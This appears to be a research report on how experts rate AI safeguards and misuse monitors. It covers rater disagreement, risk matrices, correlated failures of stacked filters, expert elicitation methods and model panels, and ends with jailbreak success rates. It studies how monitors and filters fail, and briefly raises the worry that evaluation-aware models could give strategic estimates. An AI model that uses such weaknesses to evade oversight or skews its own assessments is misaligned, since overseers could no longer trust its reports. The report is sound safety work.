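Rating an AI safeguard requires even more guesswork than assigning a CVSS score. A rater of a misuse monitor might have to guess how long the attacker will keep trying, whether other people have shared a working method, and how the developer's staff respond to alerts. If guesswork explains why CVSS scores change, ratings of safeguards should change at least as often.

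But some raters follow a rule that is easy to repeat, as one psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study did for boundaries. A developer's committee can also reread its earlier reasons, which would make its ratings more consistent, although the committee might just be copying its old answer.

A fair test has to distinguish raters who change their minds about the same evidence from raters who respond to new evidence. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" followed new incidents, so it is not a sign of unreliability. Organisers would need to give the same raters the same evidence again after six months, mixed with new cases and without their earlier answers. If fewer than 10% of the ratings moved to a different band, the prediction would be wrong. The safeguards should be spread over several bands, because raters who call everything "low" would be consistent even if they could not tell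 the safeguards apart.

### Undefined words and missing context

Raters who understand a term differently are answering different questions. CVSS users disagreed about what counted as "Scope", and CERT/CC's analysts agreed far more about whether attacks were happening than about what the consequences would be. The vocabulary of AI safeguards is less settled than CVSS's, so raters have more opportunities to misunderstand each other.

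In Yang's study, for example, some of the AI checkers responded to a suspicious action by sending it to a human for review. Whether this counts as stopping the action depends on whether a human is there to review it, and Yang had no data on that. Changing whether it counted reversed five of the study's conclusions, although every measurement stayed the same.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for words that express probability. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. US intelligence guidelines define each term as a range, such as 5% to 20% for "very unlikely". If a reader answers 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

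| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| The words alone | 32% |
| A link to a table of definitions | 39% |
| Definitions that appear under the mouse pointer | 40% |
| Numbers in brackets after the words | 66% |

The table of definitions helped little, partly because fewer than half of the readers who had the link opened it. A developer that defines "low" in an appendix should expect a similar result. Readers also varied more on negative terms, which writers of safety documents need most. The standard deviation of readers' best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

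Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks*, studied smaller risks. They asked 49 surgeons which expressions they used with patients and got 84 different ones. For each of the ten most common, including "low risk", laypeople had a higher probability in mind than surgeons did. They then showed another group ten probabilities between 0.01% and 60% and asked for a suitable expression for each. Only 14 of 94 people gave ten different expressions. Harris and colleagues warn against using words when probabilities are low but differ greatly, as they may when a developer has to choose between "low" and "very low" for a catastrophe.

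Official scales can add to the confusion. European medicine leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects 5% of patients, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls a 5% chance "very unlikely". Willems, Albers and Smeets found in *Variability in the interpretation of probability phrases used in Dutch news articles* that even statisticians disagreed about what such phrases meant.

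Clear definitions can produce very high agreement. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) had three AI models grade the severity of what AI agents did, using a scale with defined levels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the ratings, though reliable, were invalid in some cases. When a later step made an attack worse, all three models mistakenly graded the attack only by its worst single action.

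Definitions may also help human raters less. The three psychiatrists worked from written descriptions of each score and had a practice session, but they still agreed poorly. A randomised experiment could measure how much definitions help with safeguards. Half of the raters would see only "How effective is this filter?", and the other half would see the same question with the attacker, harm, baseline and period specified. If the second group agreed no better than the first, the prediction would be wrong, and the disagreement would have to come from differences in knowledge or values.

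### Labels and what happens afterwards

A high CVSS score is a weak guide to whether attackers will exploit a flaw, because the label covers too wide a range of outcomes and measures something other than exploitation. Labels for AI safeguards are likely to have the same problems. "Strong" could describe filters that let through one attack in 50 or one in 5,000, and a rater may call a safeguard strong because it is well designed or thoroughly documented.

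Combining labels can add to the errors. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that sets a priority by combining a rating of how often something happens with a rating of how bad it is. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

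*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest rating for frequency, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the small leak is rated a "medium" risk and the large one "high". Yet the small leak spills 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

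Risk matrices do worst when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox calls them "worse than useless" for such risks because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. In an invented example, a probability above 50% counts as high, as does damage above $50 million. A risk gets "low" priority if neither is high and "medium" if one is.

| Threat | Chance in a year | Damage | Priority | Expected loss |
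|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | $40 million | Low | $18 million |
| B | 35% | $45 million | Low | $15.8 million |
| C | 60% | $10 million | Medium | $6 million |
| D | 10% | $70 million | Medium | $7 million |

The matrix ranks C and D above A and B, so it gets all four of those comparisons wrong, whereas random guessing would get about half of them right. Misuse of AI probably follows this pattern, since petty fraud is common and attempts at mass murder are rare.

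Some of these errors come from careless design. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the oil and gas papers examined in one review coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some "red" cells were less risky than some "yellow" ones. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a more coherent framework for public warnings and a method for evaluating those warnings. Forecasters can make good use of such a method because they soon learn whether a warning was right, but a developer that warns of a catastrophe, or decides not to, gets no such feedback.

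The prediction applies to labels based on judgement rather than test results. If a developer calls a filter "strong" because it withstood thousands of varied attacks last week, the label should predict next week's results fairly well. EPSS, which is trained on recorded attacks, identifies exploited flaws far better than CVSS, and ratings of safeguards could also improve by using records of attacks.

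To test the prediction, experts could label 30 safeguards before anyone attacks them. Teams with equal time and money would then try to defeat each one. A rank correlation above 0.7 between the labels and the attackers' failure rates would refute the prediction. Neither the prediction nor a developer's claim that its labels are accurate can be tested for catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to compare with the labels.

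### Having a safeguard and having one that works

The last prediction extends Woods and Seymour's conclusion about security controls to AI safeguards. The name of a control or safeguard leaves out how much of the system it covers, how it is configured and what happens when it raises an alarm. Suppose one developer's monitor reads only 60% of conversations and catches 95% of the misuse in them. It catches 57% of all misuse. A cruder monitor that reads every conversation and catches 80% of the misuse does much better, yet both developers can truthfully report that they monitor for misuse.

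This might matter less for AI. Thousands of companies install the same security products, and many do it badly. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can apply one filter to every user, which makes uneven deployment less likely. If the leading developers all implemented their safeguards about equally well, most of the remaining differences would come from which safeguards they had.

To test whether detailed records of safeguards predict attackers' success better than checklists do, researchers would need two descriptions of each developer's safeguards: a yes-or-no checklist, and an outside assessor's record of coverage, settings and response times. Independent teams would then attack the systems. If the checklist predicted their success as well as the detailed record did, the hypothesis would be wrong. There are only about a dozen leading developers, so the test would have to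 include many of the smaller companies that build products on their models.

### Three filters with the same rating

Implementation also determines whether several safeguards fail together. Suppose a developer puts three filters in a row and each stops 90% of harmful attempts. If the filters fail independently, only 0.1% of attempts get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose half of each filter's failures come from attempts that defeat all three, perhaps because the filters share a model or some training data. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, describes how to calculate the effect of such a common cause for two barriers. For three similar filters, the share that gets through is

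c + (1 − c) × q³

Here c is the share of attempts that defeat all three filters at once, and q is the chance that a filter fails on any other attempt. Each filter misses 10%, and half of that is shared, so c is 0.05 and q is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05

About 5% of harmful attempts now get through, 50 times as many as before. An expert who rated each filter separately would correctly give the same three ratings in both cases.

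The shared weakness also changes which improvements are worth making. If the developer halves the failures the filters don't share, each filter's rating rises from 90% to 92.5%, but 5% of attempts still get through. Adding a fourth filter with the same weakness doesn't help either. Fixing the shared weakness would cut the share of attempts that get through to about 0.015%.

Yang's measurements suggest that it is realistic for two safeguards to share half of their failures. Yang gave AI checkers 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two of the checkers each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with about 1.1% if their misses had been independent. One of these checkers did much better when combined with a simple set of rules that looks for dangerous patterns in the text. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair together missed 1.3%, about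 what would be expected if their misses were independent.

Yang also found that a safeguard's own score was a poor guide to what it added to the whole system. Extra rules cut the rule set's own misses by at least a fifth, but they caught nothing that any combination of three AI checkers had let through. A rater who judged the rules separately would have given credit for an improvement that made no difference overall. The study didn't include attackers who adapted to the defences, and an attacker who knows the rules can get around them. It also can't show whether the AI checkers share a weakness or whether some actions are hard for all of them to judge.

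Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs that people had written separately would also fail separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus with 48 AI-written programs, which also had many failures in common. It also reports evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If so, combining safeguards built from AI models could add less and less protection, even as each safeguard improves.

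The same question arises for training methods meant to make models behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, where a disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if the methods always fail together. They compared seven methods against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these. Some would fail, for instance, if developers were unwilling to accept the extra cost or loss of performance that safety requires.

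According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, and the assumption is rarely justified. A developer can check whether filters fail independently by attacking all three at once and comparing the share of attempts that get through with the product of the separate failure rates. Even 1,000 varied attempts would distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 5%, because about one attempt would get through at 0.1% and about 50 at 5%.

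## Structured elicitation and its record

Many of the ratings discussed so far came from experts who answered a vague question on a loosely defined scale. In structured expert elicitation, organisers instead define the quantity they want, ask each expert for a number and a range, and combine the answers by a set rule. Researchers have used this method for nuclear accidents, volcanic hazards and rising sea levels, where they needed numbers before they had enough data.

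### Delphi and IDEA

The MIT-led study of 24 AI risks used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how experts start from the same briefing and give private estimates with written reasons. A facilitator then gives them an anonymous summary that includes the arguments behind unusually high and low answers, and they revise their estimates in rounds until the answers settle.

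Anonymity keeps a famous professor's reputation from swaying the other experts, but it doesn't stop people from shifting their answers towards the middle. The method is also slow. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and a US assessment of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter variant that lets the experts talk to each other. The experts first study the evidence and give private estimates. They then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, mainly to check whether they understood the question the same way. They don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates mathematically.

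*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA's four-part question, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. The expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. Because experts choose their own confidence level, the organisers have to convert the ranges to the same level. A simple way is to widen or narrow them in proportion. If an expert's best guess is 30%, with a range of 20% to 45% and 60% confidence, the equivalent 90% range extends one and a half times as far on each side, from 15% to 52.5%.

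In the last step, the rule for combining the experts' answers can change the result considerably. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. Their median is 0.3%, their mean is about 1.3%, and their geometric mean (the fifth root of the product) is about 0.2%. An organiser who chooses the rule after seeing the answers can therefore choose which of these results to report.

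### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who estimate well on additional seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know but the experts don't. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, the seed questions were about past changes in food prices. For AI safeguards, they could come from completed attack tests.

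For each question, an expert usually gives a 5% value, a 50% value and a 95% value. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first value, a 45% chance that it is between the first and second, a 45% chance that it is between the second and third, and a 5% chance that it is above the third. If a calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values should therefore fall into these four ranges, respectively.

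Now take an overconfident expert whose counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Ten of the 20 true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only two. Cooke's test statistic compares the actual counts with the expected ones:

2 × [5 ln(5/1) + 5 ln(5/9) + 5 ln(5/9) + 5 ln(5/1)] ≈ 20.4

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. This probability is about 0.0001 under a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of bins).

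The score falls very steeply as the ranges get too narrow:

| Counts in the four bins | True values outside the 90% range | Test statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

Excessive caution costs much less. An expert whose ranges catch all 20 values, with ten on each side of the median, still scores 0.24.

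If calibration were everything, experts could do well by giving enormous ranges. The second score, information, rewards narrow ones. The organisers first set a background range for each question, which covers all the experts' numbers and the true value, plus 10% on each side. Then they measure how far the expert's distribution departs from one spread evenly over that range:

information = sum over the four bins of p × ln(p / r)

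Here p is the bin's probability (0.05 or 0.45) and r is the share of the background range the bin covers. If the background range for a question is 0% to 100%, a cautious expert who answers 10%, 30% and 60% gets an information score of 0.41. An expert who answers 28%, 30% and 33% gets 2.40. An expert's final information score is the average over the questions.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration times their information. If the cautious expert has the ideal counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1, the overconfident expert has 5, 5, 5 and 5, and these ranges are typical of both, the products are 0.41 and about 0.0003. The overconfident expert has nearly six times as much information but gets less than 0.1% of the weight. This expert would probably get none, because the model also drops everyone below a calibration cut-off. The organisers score the combined forecast on the seed questions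 as if it were one more expert, and choose the cut-off that gives it the best score.

### Whether the weights help

The natural alternative to Cooke's weights is a plain average of the experts' distributions. Early comparisons favoured Cooke's weights, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains why those results were too favourable. Researchers had scored both methods with Cooke's own formula and on the same seed questions used to set the weights, both of which gave Cooke's method an advantage.

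Cross-validation answers half of this objection. Researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the weighted judgments on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur only about once in a thousand times.

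However, on the questions held back, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but had only about three quarters of their calibration score. They won because cross-validation still uses Cooke's formula, which multiplies the two scores, to choose the winner. For a safeguard against a catastrophe, the wider and better calibrated equally weighted forecasts might be preferable, because a range that is too narrow could lead to a disastrous release.

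Other critics object to the weights themselves. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's point that the weights are uncertain, a problem equal weighting avoids. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so if two experts are both perfectly calibrated, one will get more than three times the other's score by luck about a third of the time. More seed questions don't prevent this, though they help separate good experts from bad ones.

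Adding seed questions may not add much evidence. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) points out that the calibration score treats the questions as independent, and they often aren't. If all 20 questions concern food prices in one year, an expert who failed to foresee one currency shock may miss most of them. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions supplied about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

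Allowing for this can change an expert's score greatly. If the 20 questions in the worked example counted as only 12, the overconfident expert's statistic would fall from 20.4 to about 12.3, and the calibration score would rise nearly 50-fold, from 0.0001 to about 0.007, which is still bad. Calleo also applied plausible corrections to 45 published studies, and in 29% to 44% of them more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts.

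On this evidence, Cooke's model is good at identifying people whose ranges are far too narrow, but much less reliable for deciding which of two decent experts deserves more weight. Even organisers who prefer equal weights have a reason to include seed questions, because without them nobody would know when half of an expert's 90% ranges miss the true value.

### Estimating how often attacks succeed

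Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt applied Cooke's model to a task similar to rating safeguards. In *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (2012), security experts estimated how often an attacker would succeed in running their own code on someone else's machine. The 24 scenarios, 16 for servers and eight for users' computers, varied in their defences and conditions. The weighted estimates ranged from 15% to 67% for servers and from 43% to 67% for users' computers.

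The question specifies the attack, and the answer is a rate that somebody could in principle measure. When two scenarios differ in only one protection, the difference between their success rates is an estimate of what that protection adds.

Experts sometimes gave inaccurate estimates even when the questions were good. *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2012) compared experts' estimates with real attacks during a cyber defence exercise. The estimates were generally fairly inaccurate, though weighting the experts by their expertise probably improved the result. An exercise differs from ordinary network defence, but the experts knew what environment they were estimating for.

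### From benchmark scores to the chance of an attack

The first attempts to apply these methods to AI have mostly estimated how much a model helps an attacker. Experts also need this estimate to rate a safeguard, because a filter can't remove more risk than the model adds.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, held a two-hour online workshop using IDEA. The experts considered a criminal group attacking a large American company and estimated the chance that the group completes one step of the attack, developing and deploying working malware. Forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI. The workshop's experts then saw five hacking challenges from Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks. For each one, they assumed it was the hardest task the group's AI model could solve. The easiest had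 taken the fastest human team seven minutes, and the hardest five and a half hours.

The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. The second range is wide because the experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. Group A thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than solving isolated puzzles.

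The individual answers show how this happened. These are the estimates for the fourth task:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the experts' answers closer together within each group, but it widened the gap between the groups' averages from about 18 percentage points to 25. With only one group, the organisers would have seen either three experts within five points of each other or two in perfect agreement, and might have concluded that the question was nearly settled. Five people are too few to show how often this happens, but their results show why agreement after a discussion is poor evidence of reliability unless a second group that hasn't heard the discussion reaches the same answer.

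The gap between the two groups' estimates would also affect their ratings of a safeguard. The experts assumed that the criminals already had full access to the model, for example through a jailbreak. If a perfect filter removed that access, the criminals' chance of success would return to the 25% baseline. That would be a 57% reduction from Group A's average estimate of 58%, but a 24% reduction from Group B's 33%. The groups' ratings would differ by more than a factor of two even if they agreed that the filter was perfect.

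The workshop had obvious weaknesses, most of which Murray and colleagues acknowledge. The experts had only 15 minutes per task, including discussion. They saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt inclined to raise their number each time. Of the 20 people invited, nine took part. Two of them left halfway, and the organisers discarded the answers of two more who had misunderstood the question. Participants also kept asking for details that the scenario left out, such as how good the company's defences were and how long the criminals had.

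### Building a whole risk model

The method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues published in December 2025 extends this from one step to an entire attack. It has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate all of these without AI, mainly from past incidents.
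4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how capable an AI model is at the relevant tasks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change with models of increasing capability.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times.

The result is a distribution of expected yearly damage. A developer could run the model with and without a safeguard, or find which step a safeguard should block to reduce damage the most.

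One small test of the method is worth copying. The organisers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer and three planted errors provide only weak evidence that reviewers catch most mistakes, but most reviews of AI safeguards provide less.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine experts gave two rounds of estimates for one of them. The estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. Part of the reason is that a 50% chance of success can at most double, while the number of attackers could grow tenfold or a hundredfold. The estimates also varied more for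 more capable hypothetical AI models, which would most need safeguards.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI models available at the time raised the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published the figures partly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

The main obstacle is the amount of expert time required. Producing one risk model may take a panel up to a month of part-time work, and the panel's members must understand both AI and the field in question. For this reason, only one of the nine models had a human panel, and language models supplied the estimates for the other eight.

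### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked directly how much safeguards would reduce a catastrophic risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions.

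| Assumption | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a package of safeguards. Developers would keep their most capable models' weights private and add protection against jailbreaks, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

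By these medians, the package removes 68% of the total risk and 89% of the risk that AI added. Unlike a rating of "strongly agree", these figures estimate the size of the effect, but only for the package as a whole. Crediting the effect to jailbreak protection could be badly wrong, since DNA screening would also stop people who got their instructions elsewhere. Like the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues, these forecasters were told to assume that the measures were in place, so their estimates leave out the chance that a developer implements them badly.

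A second estimate is similar in size. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that a large increase in amateurs' abilities would raise the risk from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed it gave similar medians, but their agreement is weak confirmation because the document they were reviewing contained the estimate.

The forecasters also disagree widely, which a median doesn't show. In a later survey by the same institute, 77 forecasters estimated a similar risk for 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If a regulator's limit were 0.1%, choosing a different expert could easily change the decision.

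The median participant expected AI to match the top virology team after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts had said that such a result would raise the risk fivefold, to 1.5%. Yet the median in the later survey, conducted after o3's result, was still 0.3%. That survey had different participants, who may not have known about the result, and it defined an outbreak slightly more broadly. Even so, conditional forecasts seem to be an unreliable guide to what forecasters believe once the condition has been met.

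### Forecasts checked against a trial

The later survey is especially valuable because some of its predictions could be checked against the results of a trial. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three main tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report how accurate these predictions were in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

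| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' estimates fell between those of the other two groups. Every group's median was too high for both conditions, so no weighted average of the three could have been correct. Cooke's model can shift weight from the worst estimators to the best, but here even the best estimators' figure for the AI group was three times too high.

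The superforecasters were more accurate than the virologists on the raw percentages, but the virologists were closer on the multiplying effect of AI, which is more like what a safeguard rating needs. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, and the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. The actual success rate with AI was about 0.8 times the rate without it. The virologists seem to have greatly overestimated novices in general rather than AI in particular. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups are small and that one noisy result can't establish which kind of expertise is better.

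The trial was also noisy, since the percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. The upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 13%, which rules out the 27% that the median forecaster expected with AI. AI may still have helped somewhat, and the trial provides little evidence about the much stronger models released since.

Learning the trial's result changed the forecasters' estimates of the risk of a major outbreak only slightly. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of estimates also became much narrower, but some of that may be because the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the result, and moved toward them.

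The estimates of the 15 forecasters who scored best on 12 questions with known answers provide a rough test of what performance weighting would achieve. Their median for a major outbreak was 0.18%, not far from the whole group's 0.3%. The middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%, a factor of more than 70. People who were good at predicting a laboratory trial disagreed about a catastrophe almost as much as everyone else, which suggests that seed questions about small, measurable events may not identify who is right about large ones.

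### Language models in place of experts

Panels of language models are attractive because they take minutes, while a human panel can take a month of scarce experts' time. Lorenz and Fritz ran the Delphi method with five simulated experts, all copies of the same model. Each was given a different invented background, such as having worked as a malware analyst or an intelligence officer. Another copy acted as facilitator.

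The researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers. The simulated experts saw how various AI agents had performed on three cybersecurity benchmarks and predicted the result of an agent that had been left out. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and true results was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions on two of the benchmarks were little better than noise, or worse, so the panels had been using knowledge about the agents.

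This is a good result, but on a fairly easy kind of question, because the panel could compare the missing agent with similar ones whose scores it had seen. Experts estimating how much a new safeguard would reduce the chance of a catastrophe have no list of similar catastrophes to compare with.

Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human experts on questions without known answers, and the results are harder to interpret. On the malware question from the 2025 workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by nearly 17. When human experts disagree that much, a simulated panel has a good chance of agreeing with some of them. In a study of ice sheets and sea level, both models' median estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimetres, against 120 for the human experts. In Murray and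 colleagues' study of nine attack types, simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of human experts but often predicted smaller increases in the number and scale of attacks.

The simulated experts' uncertainty is less trustworthy than their estimates. In the benchmark tests, their plausible ranges contained the truth only 39% to 80% of the time, though the ranges had no stated confidence level, so this doesn't prove overconfidence in Cooke's sense. Five invented backgrounds also aren't equivalent to five experts. On one set of questions, simulated experts based on the same model differed by only 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 after seeing the facilitator's summary. The same invented expert run on different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. An organiser who wants independent opinions should therefore use different models and look at their first answers,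 before the summary makes them more similar.

Some of the 22 experts at the 2026 workshop on risk modelling had deeper doubts about simulated experts, although many wanted to see the idea tested because human experts are scarce. Jackson and colleagues describe a problem of circularity, since the estimating tool comes from the same kind of system it is assessing. As models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their answers could become biased or even strategic. Claude's review of Anthropic's own risk assessment raises the same difficulty. Simulated experts also reflect their training data, so if most published writing about a safeguard comes from its developer, their estimates may be as optimistic as the developer's.

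Model estimates may also carry less legitimacy. A regulator who restricts a product on the advice of 20 named scientists can defend the decision in public more easily than one who relied on 20 runs of a model, even if the model is more accurate. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining the two, with humans overseeing the models' estimates. Models could sensibly estimate hundreds of quantities first, leaving human experts to focus on the few that most affect the result. But one person who reviews hundreds of plausible numbers may start approving them without checking, so organisers should insert some false ones to see whether the reviewer catches them.

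### What a better procedure can repair

Vague questions are the easiest fault to fix. In the malware workshop, one expert first answered 75% for the easiest task, while everyone else answered between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert answered 30%. The organisers published no reason, but a change that large looks more like the correction of a misunderstanding than a change of mind about malware.

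Lorenz and Fritz found a misunderstanding by reading the simulated experts' reasons. A question about the size of ransom payments came with the information that 30% of victims pay and that those victims pay $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, although the question concerned only those who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, the gap between GPT-5.1's estimates and the human experts' almost disappeared. If the researchers had collected only numbers, the gap would have looked like a real disagreement about ransomware.

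The three elicitation procedures can also limit the influence of dominant voices, to different degrees. Private first estimates record what each person thought before hearing the others, and Delphi's summaries keep later rounds anonymous. IDEA offers somewhat less protection because participants talk to each other directly. In a group of three or four, one persuasive person may sway everyone, so organisers should use more than one group and publish the first estimates along with the final ones.

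Overconfidence is harder to correct but fairly easy to detect. Asking experts for their lower and upper limits before their best guess may help them consider how they could be wrong, and seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows, show whether their ranges are wide enough. But an expert may be well calibrated about filters that face thousands of attacks a day and still be badly overconfident about a safeguard against an event that has never happened.

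No procedure can extract knowledge that experts don't have. Nobody knew how much AI would help novices in a laboratory until Active Site ran its trial, and 77 well-chosen people were, on the whole, wrong about it. More rounds of discussion would probably have narrowed the range around the wrong number. Jackson and colleagues see elicitation partly as a way to compensate for evaluations that don't measure what risk models need, but warn that relying on it too heavily moves the uncertainty into subjective judgement, where it is harder to see.

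When the missing fact is measurable, the money may be better spent on measuring it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should routinely run trials in which some people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with AI and others attempt it without. They recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as a fivefold increase in success. A trial the size of Active Site's would almost certainly detect a fivefold increase but would miss a doubling about 70% of the time, so experts would still have to judge how likely a doubling was and how much harm it would do.

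## Testing safeguards and correcting ratings against the results

A developer can attack its own safeguard and count what gets through. If experts include a prediction about such a test in their rating, the result can show that they were wrong, and they can learn from the error. Murray and colleagues make this point about risk models. If a model predicts that AI will multiply some kind of damage by ten and the damage hardly changes, its makers know the model needs fixing. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

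### What attack tests measure

The commonest measure is the share of attempts that succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. These are three of its results from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
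| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

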